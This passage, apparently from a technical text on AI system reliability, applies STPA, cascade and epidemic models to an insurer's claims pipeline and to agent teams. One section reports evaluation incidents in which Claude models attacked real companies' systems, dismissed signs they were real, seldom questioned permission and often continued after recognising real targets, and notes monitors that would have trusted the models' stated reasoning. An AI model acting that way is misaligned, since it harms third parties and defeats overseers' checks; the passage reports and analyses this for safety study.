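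The money can be much better spent on a check that uses different evidence. Suppose a person reads the amounts on the original forms before seeing the model's version, and catches 90% of the misreadings. Wrong payments in the corrected fault tree would fall from 22 to about 4 per 1,000. A second reviewer working from the same record would reduce them only to 20 or 21.

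## Analysing control and feedback with STPA

The insurer overpays the customer who renewed in June even though every component handles the claim as specified, so better reviewers would not prevent the overpayment. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards like this one, which can arise without a faulty component. The analyst studies the commands that the parts of a system give each other and the information on which each command is based.

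### Safety as a control problem

STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), Leveson's theory of accidents. In this theory, a system is safe as long as commands and feedback keep it within certain limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft or a payment no larger than the customer's cover. The system can exceed those limits when a part breaks or when a working part acts on bad information.

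The basic unit in STPA is a control loop, in which a controller gives commands to a process and gets feedback from it. The controller may be a person, a program, an agent or a whole organisation. It chooses each command by applying decision rules (STPA's "control algorithm") to its beliefs about the process (the "process model"). If the beliefs are wrong, good rules can still produce a dangerous command.

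A Lufthansa A320 crashed for this reason at Warsaw in 1993. Its software blocked the thrust reversers, which slow a plane after landing, until it detected that the plane was on the ground. It relied on two signs, 6.3 tons of weight on each main landing-gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more (Thomas, 2018). In a crosswind, the plane touched down on one side first, and its wheels slid on the wet runway instead of turning. The reversers stayed off for nine seconds, by which time the plane had used more than half the runway. Two people died. The software had worked as designed, and Airbus later cut the weight threshold to 2 tons.

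Sometimes the controller needs feedback that doesn't exist. Leveson and Thomas describe a university flight simulator whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted well in the real aircraft. In a real plane, pilots ease off the brake when they feel the nose dip slightly as the plane stops. The simulator did not reproduce the dip, so pilots braked longer and harder, and the best fix was to change the software.

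### The four steps in the claims pipeline

The analyst first names the losses that the people involved want to avoid, then the hazards that could lead to them. The insurer could lose money, and its customers could go without money they are owed. The hazards are that an approved payment exceeds the customer's cover or that a valid claim stays unpaid. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and leaving component names out of it. "The extraction model misreads a form", for example, is a cause rather than a hazard, and starting from one cause makes it easy to overlook the others. The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a constraint, such as "an approved payment must not exceed the customer's cover". A further constraint requires the insurer to detect and recover any overpayments that still occur.

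The next step is to draw the control structure, with commands running down the page and feedback running up. For the claims pipeline, this adds the claims manager, who was not on the dependency map. The manager never handles a claim but sets the payment rules.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claims manager | Set the payment rules; suspend automatic payments | Monthly totals; customer complaints |
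| Assessor agent | Ask the customer for documents | The documents |
| Reviewer agent | Approve payment; return a claim to the assessor | The revised decision |
| Payment tool | Order a bank transfer | The bank's confirmation |

The table already shows two problems. The reviewer never learns whether a payment it approved was right. The claims manager hears from customers, but underpaid customers are much more likely to complain than overpaid ones. A manager who loosens the rules after every batch of complaints will slowly increase overpayments, and the falling number of complaints will look like an improvement.

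In the third step, the analyst asks how each command could be unsafe. An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context, or the absence of a command that the situation requires. STPA divides unsafe control actions into four types, applied here to the reviewer's command "approve payment".

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | Reviewer does not approve a claim that is valid | Valid claim stays unpaid |
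| The controller gives the command | Reviewer approves a payment above the cover in force on the day of the accident | Payment exceeds cover |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Reviewer approves before the repair invoice arrives, and the invoice shows a lower cost | Payment exceeds cover |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | Does not apply to a single payment | – |

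The last type applies only to commands that have a duration. If the insurer paid for a hire car every week until a garage finished the repair, an approval that continued after the customer had their own car back would be an example of this type. Because "approve payment" includes an amount, the analyst should also consider amounts that are too high or too low.

Each entry must state the true situation, not what the controller believes. "Reviewer approves a payment that it wrongly thinks is covered" mixes the unsafe command with one possible cause, which the analyst identifies in a later step. The analyst keeps an entry even when a safeguard exists, because STPA covers the worst case, in which the safeguard may not work.

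Leveson and Thomas state that the four types of unsafe control action are provably complete. That guarantee does not extend to the contexts, which the analyst still has to identify. An analyst who wrote "above the customer's cover" without adding "on the day of the accident" might never notice the June renewal.

The final step is to work out loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe command might occur. For an approval above the customer's cover, they include:

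- Inadequate decision rules: the review prompt asks whether the decision follows from the policy, but not whether the policy was in force on the day of the accident.
- Wrong information: the record contains $750 where the customer wrote $150.
- Missing information: nobody sends the reviewer the policy that was in force in May.
- An unsafe command from above: the claims manager tells the reviewer to approve anything under $500 without checking it.

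The analyst also has to consider correct commands that are not carried out as given. For instance, the workflow software might treat a timed-out review as an approval, and the insurer would then pay a claim that the reviewer never approved.

Each scenario suggests a requirement. The lookup should search by the date of the accident. Staff should audit a random sample of paid claims and report the results to the claims manager, who would then learn about overpayments as well as underpayments.

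### Studies of STPA on AI systems

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three quite different systems: a linear model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement-learning program that sets insulin doses, and a group of text-to-image models that artists use for storyboards. They gathered much of their information from people who knew the systems. Rismani met two researchers every month for eight months to discuss the insulin program, and held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people for the image models.

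The four steps worked for all three systems, but the researchers had to adapt them to how opaque and autonomous each system was and how complex its outputs were. They published the adaptations as a guideline called PHASE. Choosing losses is also harder than in aviation, where everyone agrees that a plane crash is a loss, because people disagree about which effects of an image generator count as harm.

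Rismani and colleagues credit STPA with helping analysts find hazards that build up from several separate problems, take social causes into account, trace each harm to someone able to reduce it, and keep watching for new hazards. They drew these conclusions from reflecting on their own analyses, so the conclusions are weak evidence of how well STPA would work for another team, or of whether FMEA would have found the same hazards. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, also concluded that STPA can identify causes an unstructured analysis may miss, and suggested using it alongside capability tests and emergency procedures.

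Other researchers have used language models to draft the analysis. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, summarise two earlier evaluations of models that are now several generations old, in which at most about half the output was correct. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o the whole control structure as an image, instead of one command at a time. They report high accuracy, with an engineer rejecting bad suggestions.

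Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a drafting tool that relies less on the model's memory. Ordinary software creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type, and the model must either fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. The team then applied STPA to such tools, counting the language model, the automatic checks and the on-call engineer among the controllers. The hazards included an engineer e-mailing a report that still contained known errors, and a tampered system description steering the analysis. The team turned its findings into 29 principles for the tool, of which 21 concern what it writes, such as not inventing safety standards, and 8 concern the system around it, such as logging every call to the model.

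As a test, the tool analysed its own design, and a program searched the analysis for wording that matched the principles. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, the analysis matched 18 of the 21 writing principles and all 8 machinery principles. With a weaker pair of models, it matched 12 writing principles and 3 machinery principles.

The models could have copied the principles from the prompt, but copying is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When the team varied the prompt, the version without any principles produced the output that covered the most AI-tool hazards. This contradicted an earlier run, in which adding principles had seemed to produce full coverage. The team reports that this apparent effect disappeared when they repeated the experiment with fixed settings. Matching words show only that an analysis mentions a subject, and what it says about that subject could still be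 wrong.

### A test environment that nobody had sealed

In several security tests, Claude models attacked real organisations' systems while their prompts described the setting as a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four such incidents, all in exercises where a model had to find information hidden on a fictional company's machine. The prompts said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor the outside partner that built the tests knew this.

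STPA helps separate the mistakes, because several controllers held different wrong beliefs. The table covers the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth. For the models, it lists the beliefs they stated in their reasoning.

| Controller | Wrong belief | What was wrong with the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and its partner | The test environment has no internet connection | Nobody checked every connection beforehand or watched the tests live |
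| Claude Mythos 5 | The systems are simulated | It explained away signs that they were real |
| Internal research model | The internet it can reach is a complete replica | It tested this but misread most of the results |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The real company is part of the exercise | It almost never questioned whether it had permission |

Two of the staff's control actions were unsafe. They started the test while the connection was open, and they did not stop it when a model reached real systems. They would have had time to stop it, since each run took between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. But according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, and did so afterwards.

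It is harder to say why the models acted as they did. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had false information and seemed to believe it. In September, the company withdrew that judgment and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

The company had changed its view after experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence it was given. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In STPA's terms, both its beliefs and its decision rules were inadequate, so better information alone would not have been enough.

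By contrast, Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack significantly less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. This suggests that clear information about permission would have helped. The internal research model stopped after it recognised that its target was real, but carried on in most reruns.

A general difficulty in applying STPA to language models is that their written reasoning is only partial evidence of what drives their actions. An engineer, by contrast, can look up which signals a braking program uses to determine that a plane has landed. An analyst cannot rely on a model's written reasoning alone, so they should write scenarios for both wrong beliefs and bad decision rules, and test which applies.

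The same reasoning can mislead a monitor. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read transcripts after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. The claims pipeline has the same weakness, since its reviewer relies on the record it is supposed to check. A monitor that compared network traffic with a list of permitted systems would not depend on the model's account.

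Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is isolated, to monitor runs live and to state which systems are in scope. It also asks them to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). If someone has misconfigured the environment, the description may be false and a model can disregard it, but the instruction still applies.

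An accident is easy to fit into STPA afterwards. A team that had done the analysis before the tests would probably have listed "start the test while the environment is connected", because both the command and the context are obvious. It is much less likely that anyone would have predicted that Mythos 5 would take the year on the systems' clocks, 2026, as one sign that it was in a simulation.

### Whether the extra hazards are worth the work

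Leveson and Thomas write in the STPA handbook that, in many comparisons, STPA found every scenario that fault trees, event trees, FMECA and HAZOP found, along with many others, and at much lower cost. They also report that in some comparisons the analysts did not know the system had already had an accident, and only STPA found the cause. But both helped develop STPA, and for details the handbook refers readers only to presentations at MIT workshops. Some of the extra scenarios may also be too unlikely to matter.

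In the claims pipeline, STPA and one row of the HAZOP worksheet both find the June renewal problem. STPA has a clearer advantage in finding missing feedback. HAZOP's guide words apply to flows already in the design, so a team using them could easily overlook that nobody tells the reviewer how its approvals turned out. The other methods could also include the claims manager, but STPA makes it hard to leave the manager out.

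STPA can take considerable work. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a system with 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe control actions, one of each type per command, and 320 loss scenarios, four for each unsafe action. By the same arithmetic, the six commands in the claims pipeline could produce 24 unsafe actions and 96 scenarios. Tetteh and colleagues regard cost, not value, as the main obstacle to wider use, which is hard to reconcile with the handbook's claim that STPA is cheap. The level of detail may explain part of the disagreement. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with a few broad controllers and adding detail later, and a team that lists every software call from the beginning will have far more to do. Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects. Google judged that finding them in advance would probably have prevented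 at least four major incidents.

STPA deliberately gives no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people do not fail at random as worn parts do, so a failure probability for them has no sound basis. Their argument is too strong for the claims pipeline. The extraction model may make the same mistake every time it sees a certain form, but such forms arrive at a fairly steady rate, so the insurer can measure how often they lead to incorrect payments. The argument holds better for rare events and for systems that change quickly, where past frequencies are a poor guide.

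Without probabilities, the insurer can rank its 96 scenarios only by the losses they lead to, and most lead to the same two losses. It could use STPA to find causes missing from its fault tree, then estimate how often the important ones occur.

The results also depend heavily on who does the analysis. Leveson and Thomas call a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst", who decides where its boundary lies. If the insurer's analyst had drawn that boundary around the software, the analysis would have missed the biased complaints. Writing loss scenarios is another weak point. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure for this step, partly because new practitioners may get stuck and partly so that reviewers can look for gaps. An insurer can check how much its results depend on the analyst by having two people separately write scenarios for "approve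 payment". If their lists overlap as little as those of the two hospital teams that used FMEA, the insurer needs more than one analyst.

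## Cascade models from power grids, infrastructure and finance

STPA gives no numerical estimates, and a fault tree estimates the chance of one chosen harm. Researchers who study power grids, infrastructure and banks instead model how much of a network fails when one part fails. *Looking Forward* (2025), a paper on the reliability of AI agents, points to this research but treats the control of cascades among agents as an open problem. The models apply to an AI system only if whatever spreads through it behaves like the electricity, goods or money in the original model.

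| Model | What spreads | What the analyst needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load redistribution | Work | Each component's normal load and capacity | Share of the network that survives |
| Coupled networks | Loss of a needed resource | Links within and between two networks | Amount of damage at which both collapse |
| Inoperability model | Lost output | Strength of each dependency; size of the first outage | Lost output of every component |
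| Clearing payments | Missed payments | Each firm's debts and cash | What each firm can pay |
| DebtRank | Lost value | Loans between banks; each bank's capital | Share of total value at risk |

### Overload

When a power station fails, the flow of electricity shifts to other parts of the grid and may overload them. Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, built a simple model of this process. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of electricity or data along the shortest route between them, and a node's load *L* is the number of routes that pass through it. Its capacity *C* is somewhat larger:

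*C* = (1 + α)*L*

α is the spare capacity as a share of normal load. After a node fails, its traffic takes new routes. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity also fails, and the calculation repeats until the failures stop. The result is the size of the largest connected part of the network relative to its initial size.

Suppose three servers share the insurer's model requests equally, and each runs at 70% of its capacity. This equal split is simpler than Motter and Lai's model, which sends load along the shortest routes. If one server fails, the load on each of the other two rises to 105% of capacity. If one of those also fails, the load on the last server is 210% of its capacity. To survive the loss of one server, a group of three can run at no more than 67% of capacity, and a group of ten at no more than 90%.

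Motter and Lai simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes in which a few nodes had far more links than the rest. A random failure usually did little damage, because most nodes carried little traffic. But with 20% spare capacity, removing one of the busiest nodes affected more than 3,000 others. Even doubling every node's capacity did not prevent the loss of a fifth of the network. Networks in which every node had three links stayed intact with only 5% spare capacity. An insurer that tests its system by switching off components at random could therefore miss the worst case, the loss of a busy hub.

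### Retries and failover between providers

Many organisations plan to switch to a second model provider when the first one fails, and the backup then receives the whole load at once. *ContinuityBench* (2026), a study of such switching, encountered this problem with Google Gemini as the backup. A hundred requests switched over at the same time and exceeded the backup's rate limit, which on a free tier might be 15 requests a minute. In a simple design, each rejected request is retried after exactly two seconds, so all of them arrive together again, and a hundred requests can produce 3,000 attempts a minute. In the study, the software that routed the requests eventually crashed.

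Retries make an overload worse than Motter and Lai's model predicts, because they add load, while the model only moves it. In the three-server example, each surviving server gets 105 requests for every 100 it can handle. If senders retry every rejected request, that rises to 110 in the next round and 115 in the one after.

*ContinuityBench* recommends adding a random delay to each retry so that retries no longer coincide. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in systems with several model providers, also recommends lengthening the delay after each attempt and adding a circuit breaker, which stops sending requests to a struggling service. It simulates 100 requests switching to a provider that accepts 15 a minute. These measures do not add capacity, so the last of the 100 requests still waits about six minutes, and an insurer that normally sends 40 a minute needs a larger backup or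 a queue.

Load models suit this kind of failure well because requests, like electricity, can be counted. They do not suit false information, because it can be copied in full. After the assessor reads the $750 record, the reviewer and the archive can still receive complete copies, and faster servers would only spread it sooner. The models also count a component as working whenever it keeps up with demand, so they would treat a failover as completely successful even if the backup model misread twice as many forms as the first.

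### Networks that need each other

Some networks depend on each other, such as power stations that need computers to control them and computers that need electricity from the power stations. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks in which each node needs one particular partner in the other. A node works only if it belongs to the main connected part of its own network and its partner works.

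The cascade begins when some nodes in the first network fail at random, which makes their partners in the second network fail too. The losses break the first network into pieces, and every node outside the main piece stops working. The partners of those nodes also stop, which breaks up the second network and causes more losses in the first.

For two large random networks whose nodes have *k* links on average, both collapse completely if the share of nodes that survive the first failure is below:

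2.4554 / *k*

A single network keeps a connected core as long as more than 1 / *k* of its nodes survive, where *k* is the average number of links per node. With four links per node, a single network keeps that core until 75% of its nodes have failed, while two interdependent networks collapse after losing 39%. If 40% fail in the interdependent case, just past that point, the working share falls from 60% to 53%, 43%, 39% and 36% over the first four stages, and eventually to zero.

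The collapse comes with little warning. At the threshold, 31% of the nodes still work, but slightly more initial damage leaves none working. A single network shrinks gradually instead. *Multilayer network science* (2025), a review of research on connected networks, reports that physicists have reproduced this kind of abrupt transition in the laboratory with coupled superconductors.

Coupling also changes how networks with a few highly connected hubs respond to random failures. In a single network, the hubs help keep the remaining nodes connected. In coupled networks, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network, and it fails when that node does.

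An AI system can have the same kind of mutual dependence. If the insurer's engineers diagnose outages with an agent that runs on model M, they lose the agent whenever model M goes down. Cloudflare's customers had a similar problem in November 2025, when they could not log in to the dashboard they needed. An analyst can find these loops on the dependency map by checking what each repair tool relies on. A later section covers AI in critical infrastructure, where the original example of power and computing applies more literally.

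The threshold itself is much less useful to the insurer. It applies to very large random networks whose nodes cannot work without their partners, whereas the claims pipeline has six deliberately connected components. The model also would not count a component that passes on false information as a failure, because that component stays connected.

### Partial outages

Components often lose only part of their output. Haimes and Jiang (2001), in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*, adapted the economist Wassily Leontief's model of how industries supply one another to show how partial losses spread. The standard form of their inoperability model is:

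q = A\*q + c\*

The list q gives each component's inoperability, the share of its normal output that it fails to deliver. The table A\* gives the weight of each dependency, and c\* gives the external disturbance.

Suppose a model service is 50% inoperable. An agent depends on it with a weight of 0.9, and a claims service depends on the agent with a weight of 0.8:

- Model service: 50%
- Agent: 0.9 × 50% = 45%
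- Claims service: 0.8 × 45% = 36%

Now suppose that staff resubmit stalled claims, which puts extra load on the model service. If that link has a weight of 0.2, the model service's inoperability x satisfies x = 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.72x, which gives 58%. The claims service's inoperability rises from 36% to 42%. Solving the equation for all components at once accounts for such loops, which an analyst following a single chain would miss.

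Economists have data for the weights. *Inoperability Input-Output Model for Interdependent Infrastructure Sectors* (Haimes, Horowitz and colleagues, 2005) bases its weights on the US government's accounts of trade between industries. In that form of the model, the disturbance is a fall in demand, so losses run from customers back to suppliers. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods* (2025) uses the same approach to estimate the upstream losses from power cuts. In the example above, losses run from supplier to customer instead, so trade data would not provide the weights even if someone collected such data for AI services.

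Critics doubt that the model adds much to Leontief's. *An Inquiry Into The Economic Linkages Between The Swedish Air Transport Sector* (2023) describes Dietzenbacher and Miller's argument that an analyst can get the same answer from Leontief's model by dividing each industry's loss by its normal output. If so, the useful part is the data on who depends on whom, which the insurer would have to produce itself.

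It could do so by cutting the model service's capacity in a test and counting how many claims stall. One test is not enough, because the equation assumes effects are proportional, an assumption Haimes and Jiang treat as a first approximation. An agent might cope with a 10% cut by retrying but fail completely at 50% because every request times out.

The basic model also omits how long a loss takes to reach the next component. Barker and Santos, in *Measuring the Efficacy of Inventory with a Dynamic Input-Output Model*, add stocks of finished goods, which let an industry keep supplying its customers while its own production is down. They count backup generators as a substitute where stocks are impractical. In the claims pipeline, stored copies of policies could keep the assessor working while the database is down. But a stored policy may be out of date, so using it could lead to a wrong payment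 when waiting for the database would have caused only a harmless delay.

Inoperability measures only missing output, so an extraction model that misreads every form at full speed has an inoperability of zero. The analyst could redefine q as the share of wrong outputs, but adding the effects of several sources would then count some claims twice. A Bayesian network handles such overlaps better.

### Debts and distress

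Banks that lend to one another can also pass on losses. *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (Eisenberg and Noe, 2001) models what each firm in a group pays when some cannot meet their debts. A firm pays its debts in full if its cash plus what the other firms pay it is enough, and otherwise it pays out all of that money. Because each firm's payment depends on the others', the model solves for all the payments together. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists and is unique under mild conditions.

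Suppose bank A has $40 in cash and owes bank B $100. Bank B has $20 in cash and owes bank C $80. A pays B $40, so B has $60 and pays all of it to C. A's shortfall is $60, but C loses only $20 because B's capital absorbs the other $40.

In this model, a bank passes on a loss only when it can't pay in full. *DebtRank* (Battiston, Puliga and colleagues, 2012) assumes that distress spreads earlier, because a loan to a weakened bank is already worth less. The impact of a borrower's default on a lender is the loan divided by the lender's capital, up to a maximum of 1. If B has lent A $30 and has $100 of capital, A's default puts B at a distress level of 0.3. If C has lent B $50 and also has $100 of capital, C's level is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If the three banks have equal shares of the system's value, A's DebtRank is (0.3 + 0.15) / 3, or 15% of that value.

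Battiston and colleagues applied the measure to the 22 institutions that borrowed most from the US Federal Reserve's emergency programmes between 2008 and 2010. If each began with a 10% loss, the total loss ranged from 22% to 65%, depending on the period. Because the loans between these institutions were confidential, the researchers used shareholdings as a substitute and advised caution about the results.

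The original DebtRank lets each bank pass on distress only once. In *DebtRank* (2015), Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues removed this limit because it can understate losses where banks lend to each other in loops. Suppose two banks each lend the other an amount equal to half their own capital. If the first loses 10% of its capital, the second loses 5%, then the first loses another 2.5%, and the losses keep shrinking. If each has instead lent 1.2 times its capital, the successive losses are 10%, 12%, 14.4% and so on, until a bank fails. In general, whatever the size of the first shock, losses grow when the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of loans relative to capital is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. This eigenvalue is 0.5 in the first example and 1.2 in the second.

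Bardoscia and colleagues then ran a stress test, assuming a 0.5% fall in the value of 183 European banks' outside assets and calculating the resulting losses. They found that lending between the banks multiplied the losses by about three in normal periods and six during the crisis. They knew each bank's total lending and borrowing but had to estimate who had lent to whom.

Regulators could use such measures to decide which links to discourage. According to *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025), Poledna and Thurner simulated a tax on each new loan between banks, based on how much the loan added to systemic risk. This tax made large cascades less likely without reducing the supply of credit, whereas a tax based only on loan size did reduce the supply. Similarly, an organisation could review a proposed link between agents by considering what else would depend on it, as well as how much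 traffic it would carry.

Comparing exposure with capital also has a rough equivalent in AI systems. An assessor agent that relies entirely on the extracted record is like a bank with one large loan and little capital, and access to the original form would act as a buffer. However, a good check remains just as effective on the next claim, whereas a bank's capital shrinks as it absorbs losses.

A false statement also isn't divided among its recipients the way a loss is. B and C share A's $60 shortfall, so the more B loses, the less C does. If A instead reports $150 to both banks as $750, each receives the full error. Either bank might repeat it to a hundred others, change it to $7,500, or notice the mistake and send back a correction. Epidemic models, covered in the next section, allow for copying and recovery.

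### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share indices and futures fell by more than 5% and rebounded, all within about half an hour. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2010) reconstructs trading in the main S&P 500 futures market, using records from more than 15,000 trading accounts.

A mutual fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. When the company had sold that many contracts before, it had also taken price and time into account, and the sale had lasted more than five hours.

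High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This added a great deal of volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep the contracts. The selling program based its sales on total volume, including these trades. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If fast traders passing contracts around raised the volume to 20,000, it would try to sell 1,800.

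Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not trigger it. The traders behaved as they had over the previous three days. The crash was an emergent failure in the sense used in the first section, because each program did roughly what its designers intended.

An automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds when the next trade would have moved the price too far. The price began to climb steadily about five seconds after trading resumed, and within 21 minutes it had almost returned to its level before the fall. The insurer could add a similar safeguard by suspending payments when the hourly total passes a limit. It would work without anyone knowing the cause, but restarting would be harder than in a market, where low prices attract new buyers. Wrong precedents would still be in the archive after the pause, so someone would have to find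 them before payments resumed.

A similar failure among AI agents could also be difficult to investigate. The futures exchange had identified the buyer and seller in every trade, yet regulators did not publish their full findings until 30 September, almost five months later (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 2010). Agents from several companies may leave no common record.

### Financial tests with AI agents

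The contagion models above give each bank a fixed rule for passing on losses, whereas agents can react to what they expect others to do. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) tests this in three simulated settings. In a bank run, depositors who fear that others will withdraw have a reason to withdraw first. In debt rollover, lenders decide whether to renew a borrower's loans, and in crowdfunding, a project needs enough backers to go ahead. Groups of agents produced collective failures in these settings across model families. The study also examines rule changes that could make such failures less likely.

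*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that improving individual models in a simulated financial market could make the outcome worse for the whole market. It recommends testing populations of agents as well as single models. Both studies used simulations, which can show that a failure is possible but not how often it would happen among real firms with human staff, legal limits and money at stake.

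*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) presents a mathematical analysis that treats a foundation model shared by many agents as a common exposure, like an asset that every bank holds. As with reviewers that share a model, adding agents does not reduce the worst losses below a certain floor. A threshold like the one for connected networks determines whether trouble spreads from agent to agent. Dividing the agents into separate groups changes that threshold, but only preventing the shared fault or removing the shared dependence lowers the floor.

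An insurer can run a simple stress test with the models it already has. It might first assume that model M is unavailable for a day. Every new claim waits, but nobody receives a wrong payment as long as the software holds the claims. A load or inoperability model would register this outage but not a second scenario, in which model M stays available but misreads 10% of claims instead of 2%. The corrected fault tree then gives about 102 wrong payments per 1,000 claims, up from 22, and the true figure could be higher because the reviewer also runs on model M.

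## Predicting how errors spread among language-model agents

Epidemic models describe the spread of false statements better than power-grid or banking models do, because they allow for copying and recovery. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) adapted an epidemic model to groups of agents and derived a test for whether a small error will grow.

### The epidemic threshold

The model follows one false statement through successive rounds of work. An agent has adopted the statement if its output asserts it or depends on it. Mentioning the statement only to reject it doesn't count. The analyst needs two probabilities and a table:

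- β is the chance that an agent adopts the error in one round from one upstream agent that holds it.
- δ is the recovery rate, the chance that an agent holding the error drops it in one round.
- A is the link matrix, a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another's output and a 0 everywhere else.

If *s*ᵢ is the chance that agent *i* holds the error now, its chance in the next round is:

(1 − δ)*s*ᵢ + (1 − *s*ᵢ)[1 − ∏(1 − β*s*ⱼ)]

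The first part covers an agent that already held the error and kept it. The second covers an agent that adopts the error from at least one upstream agent. The symbol ∏ means multiplying one term for every agent *j* whose output agent *i* reads. For example, if β is 0.3 and both of an agent's two sources hold the error, the agent adopts it from neither with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and from at least one with probability 0.51.

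At the start, hardly any agents hold the error. The factor (1 − *s*ᵢ) is then close to 1, and an agent will rarely get the error from two sources at once, so the chances of adoption simply add up. With **s** as the list of all the agents' chances and I as the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged, the rule becomes:

next **s** ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA)**s**

Applying this rule repeatedly multiplies the error by 1 − δ + βρ(A) per round once the pattern has settled, where ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of A. The error grows if this factor is above 1, which is the same as:

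βρ(A) > δ

The eigenvalue ρ(A) measures how quickly copies multiply along the links. In a five-agent mesh, every agent reads the other four, so ρ(A) is 4. In a star with four workers and two-way links, the hub's message reaches four workers, and their four replies return to the hub. Copies multiply by four every two rounds, or by an average of two per round, so ρ(A) is 2. In a one-way chain, each copy moves one step per round and stops at the last agent, so ρ(A) is 0.

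The table uses β = 0.3 and δ = 0.5. The last column comes from running the full equation until it settles.

| Pattern of five agents | ρ(A) | βρ(A) / δ | Growth factor per round | Agents holding the error in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh | 4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 48% |
| Star, two-way links | 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 12% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0% |

An error above the threshold may not reach every agent, because agents eventually drop it as fast as others adopt it. The figures are also averages. In a real group of five, every agent that holds the error might drop it in the same round by chance.

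In the star, an error spreads much more if it starts at the hub than if it starts at a worker, which the growth factor does not show. The expected number of agents holding the error after one round is 0.5 + 4 × 0.3 = 1.7 if the hub starts with it and 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 if a worker does.

### What the threshold misses in a chain

A chain can be unsafe even when its ratio is 0. If each agent works only once, an error crosses four links with probability β⁴, which is under 1% when β is 0.3 but 66% when β is 0.9. The ratio is 0 in both cases because the criterion tests whether an error keeps multiplying round after round, which requires a loop. In the claims pipeline, a misread amount can cause a loss by passing just once from the extraction model to the payment tool.

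The pipeline has loops, through returned claims and the decision archive. For its nine links, ρ(A) is 1.62. With β = 0.3 and δ = 0.5, the ratio is 0.97, just below the threshold. If the two agents stopped consulting the archive, ρ(A) would fall to 1 and the ratio to 0.6. These figures are rough because the model gives every link the same β and length of round. A returned claim reaches the assessor within seconds, but a bad precedent may sit in the archive for weeks before an agent retrieves it.

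The model also assumes that each upstream agent's influence is independent. Agents that share a base model may all accept the same false statement or all reject it, so the average across runs can hide a mix of runs in which the error doesn't spread and runs in which every agent adopts it.

### Tests on six agent frameworks

Xie and colleagues first checked the equation with a harmless marker. They gave a random codeword to one of five agents, counted how many agents repeated it over five rounds, and chose the values of β and δ that best fit the counts.

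| Pattern | Fitted β | Fitted δ | Agents with the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |

The equation followed the observed curves closely, but the threshold was of little use. Because recovery was so close to zero, almost any network with a loop exceeds it. The ratio is about 59 for the mesh, infinite for the star, and 0 for the chain, even though the codeword reached nearly all the chain's agents. Agents have no reason to reject a meaningless codeword, which may explain some of the low recovery, but fits to unprotected runs with a false claim also gave recovery rates of only 0 to 0.10.

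The main test used six popular frameworks for building agent teams, with three or four agents in each. The researchers put an outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions. Every agent adopted it in five of the frameworks, including MetaGPT, whose agents worked in a chain. In the sixth, LangChain, 89% did. Some teams included reviewers, but they did not reliably stop the error.

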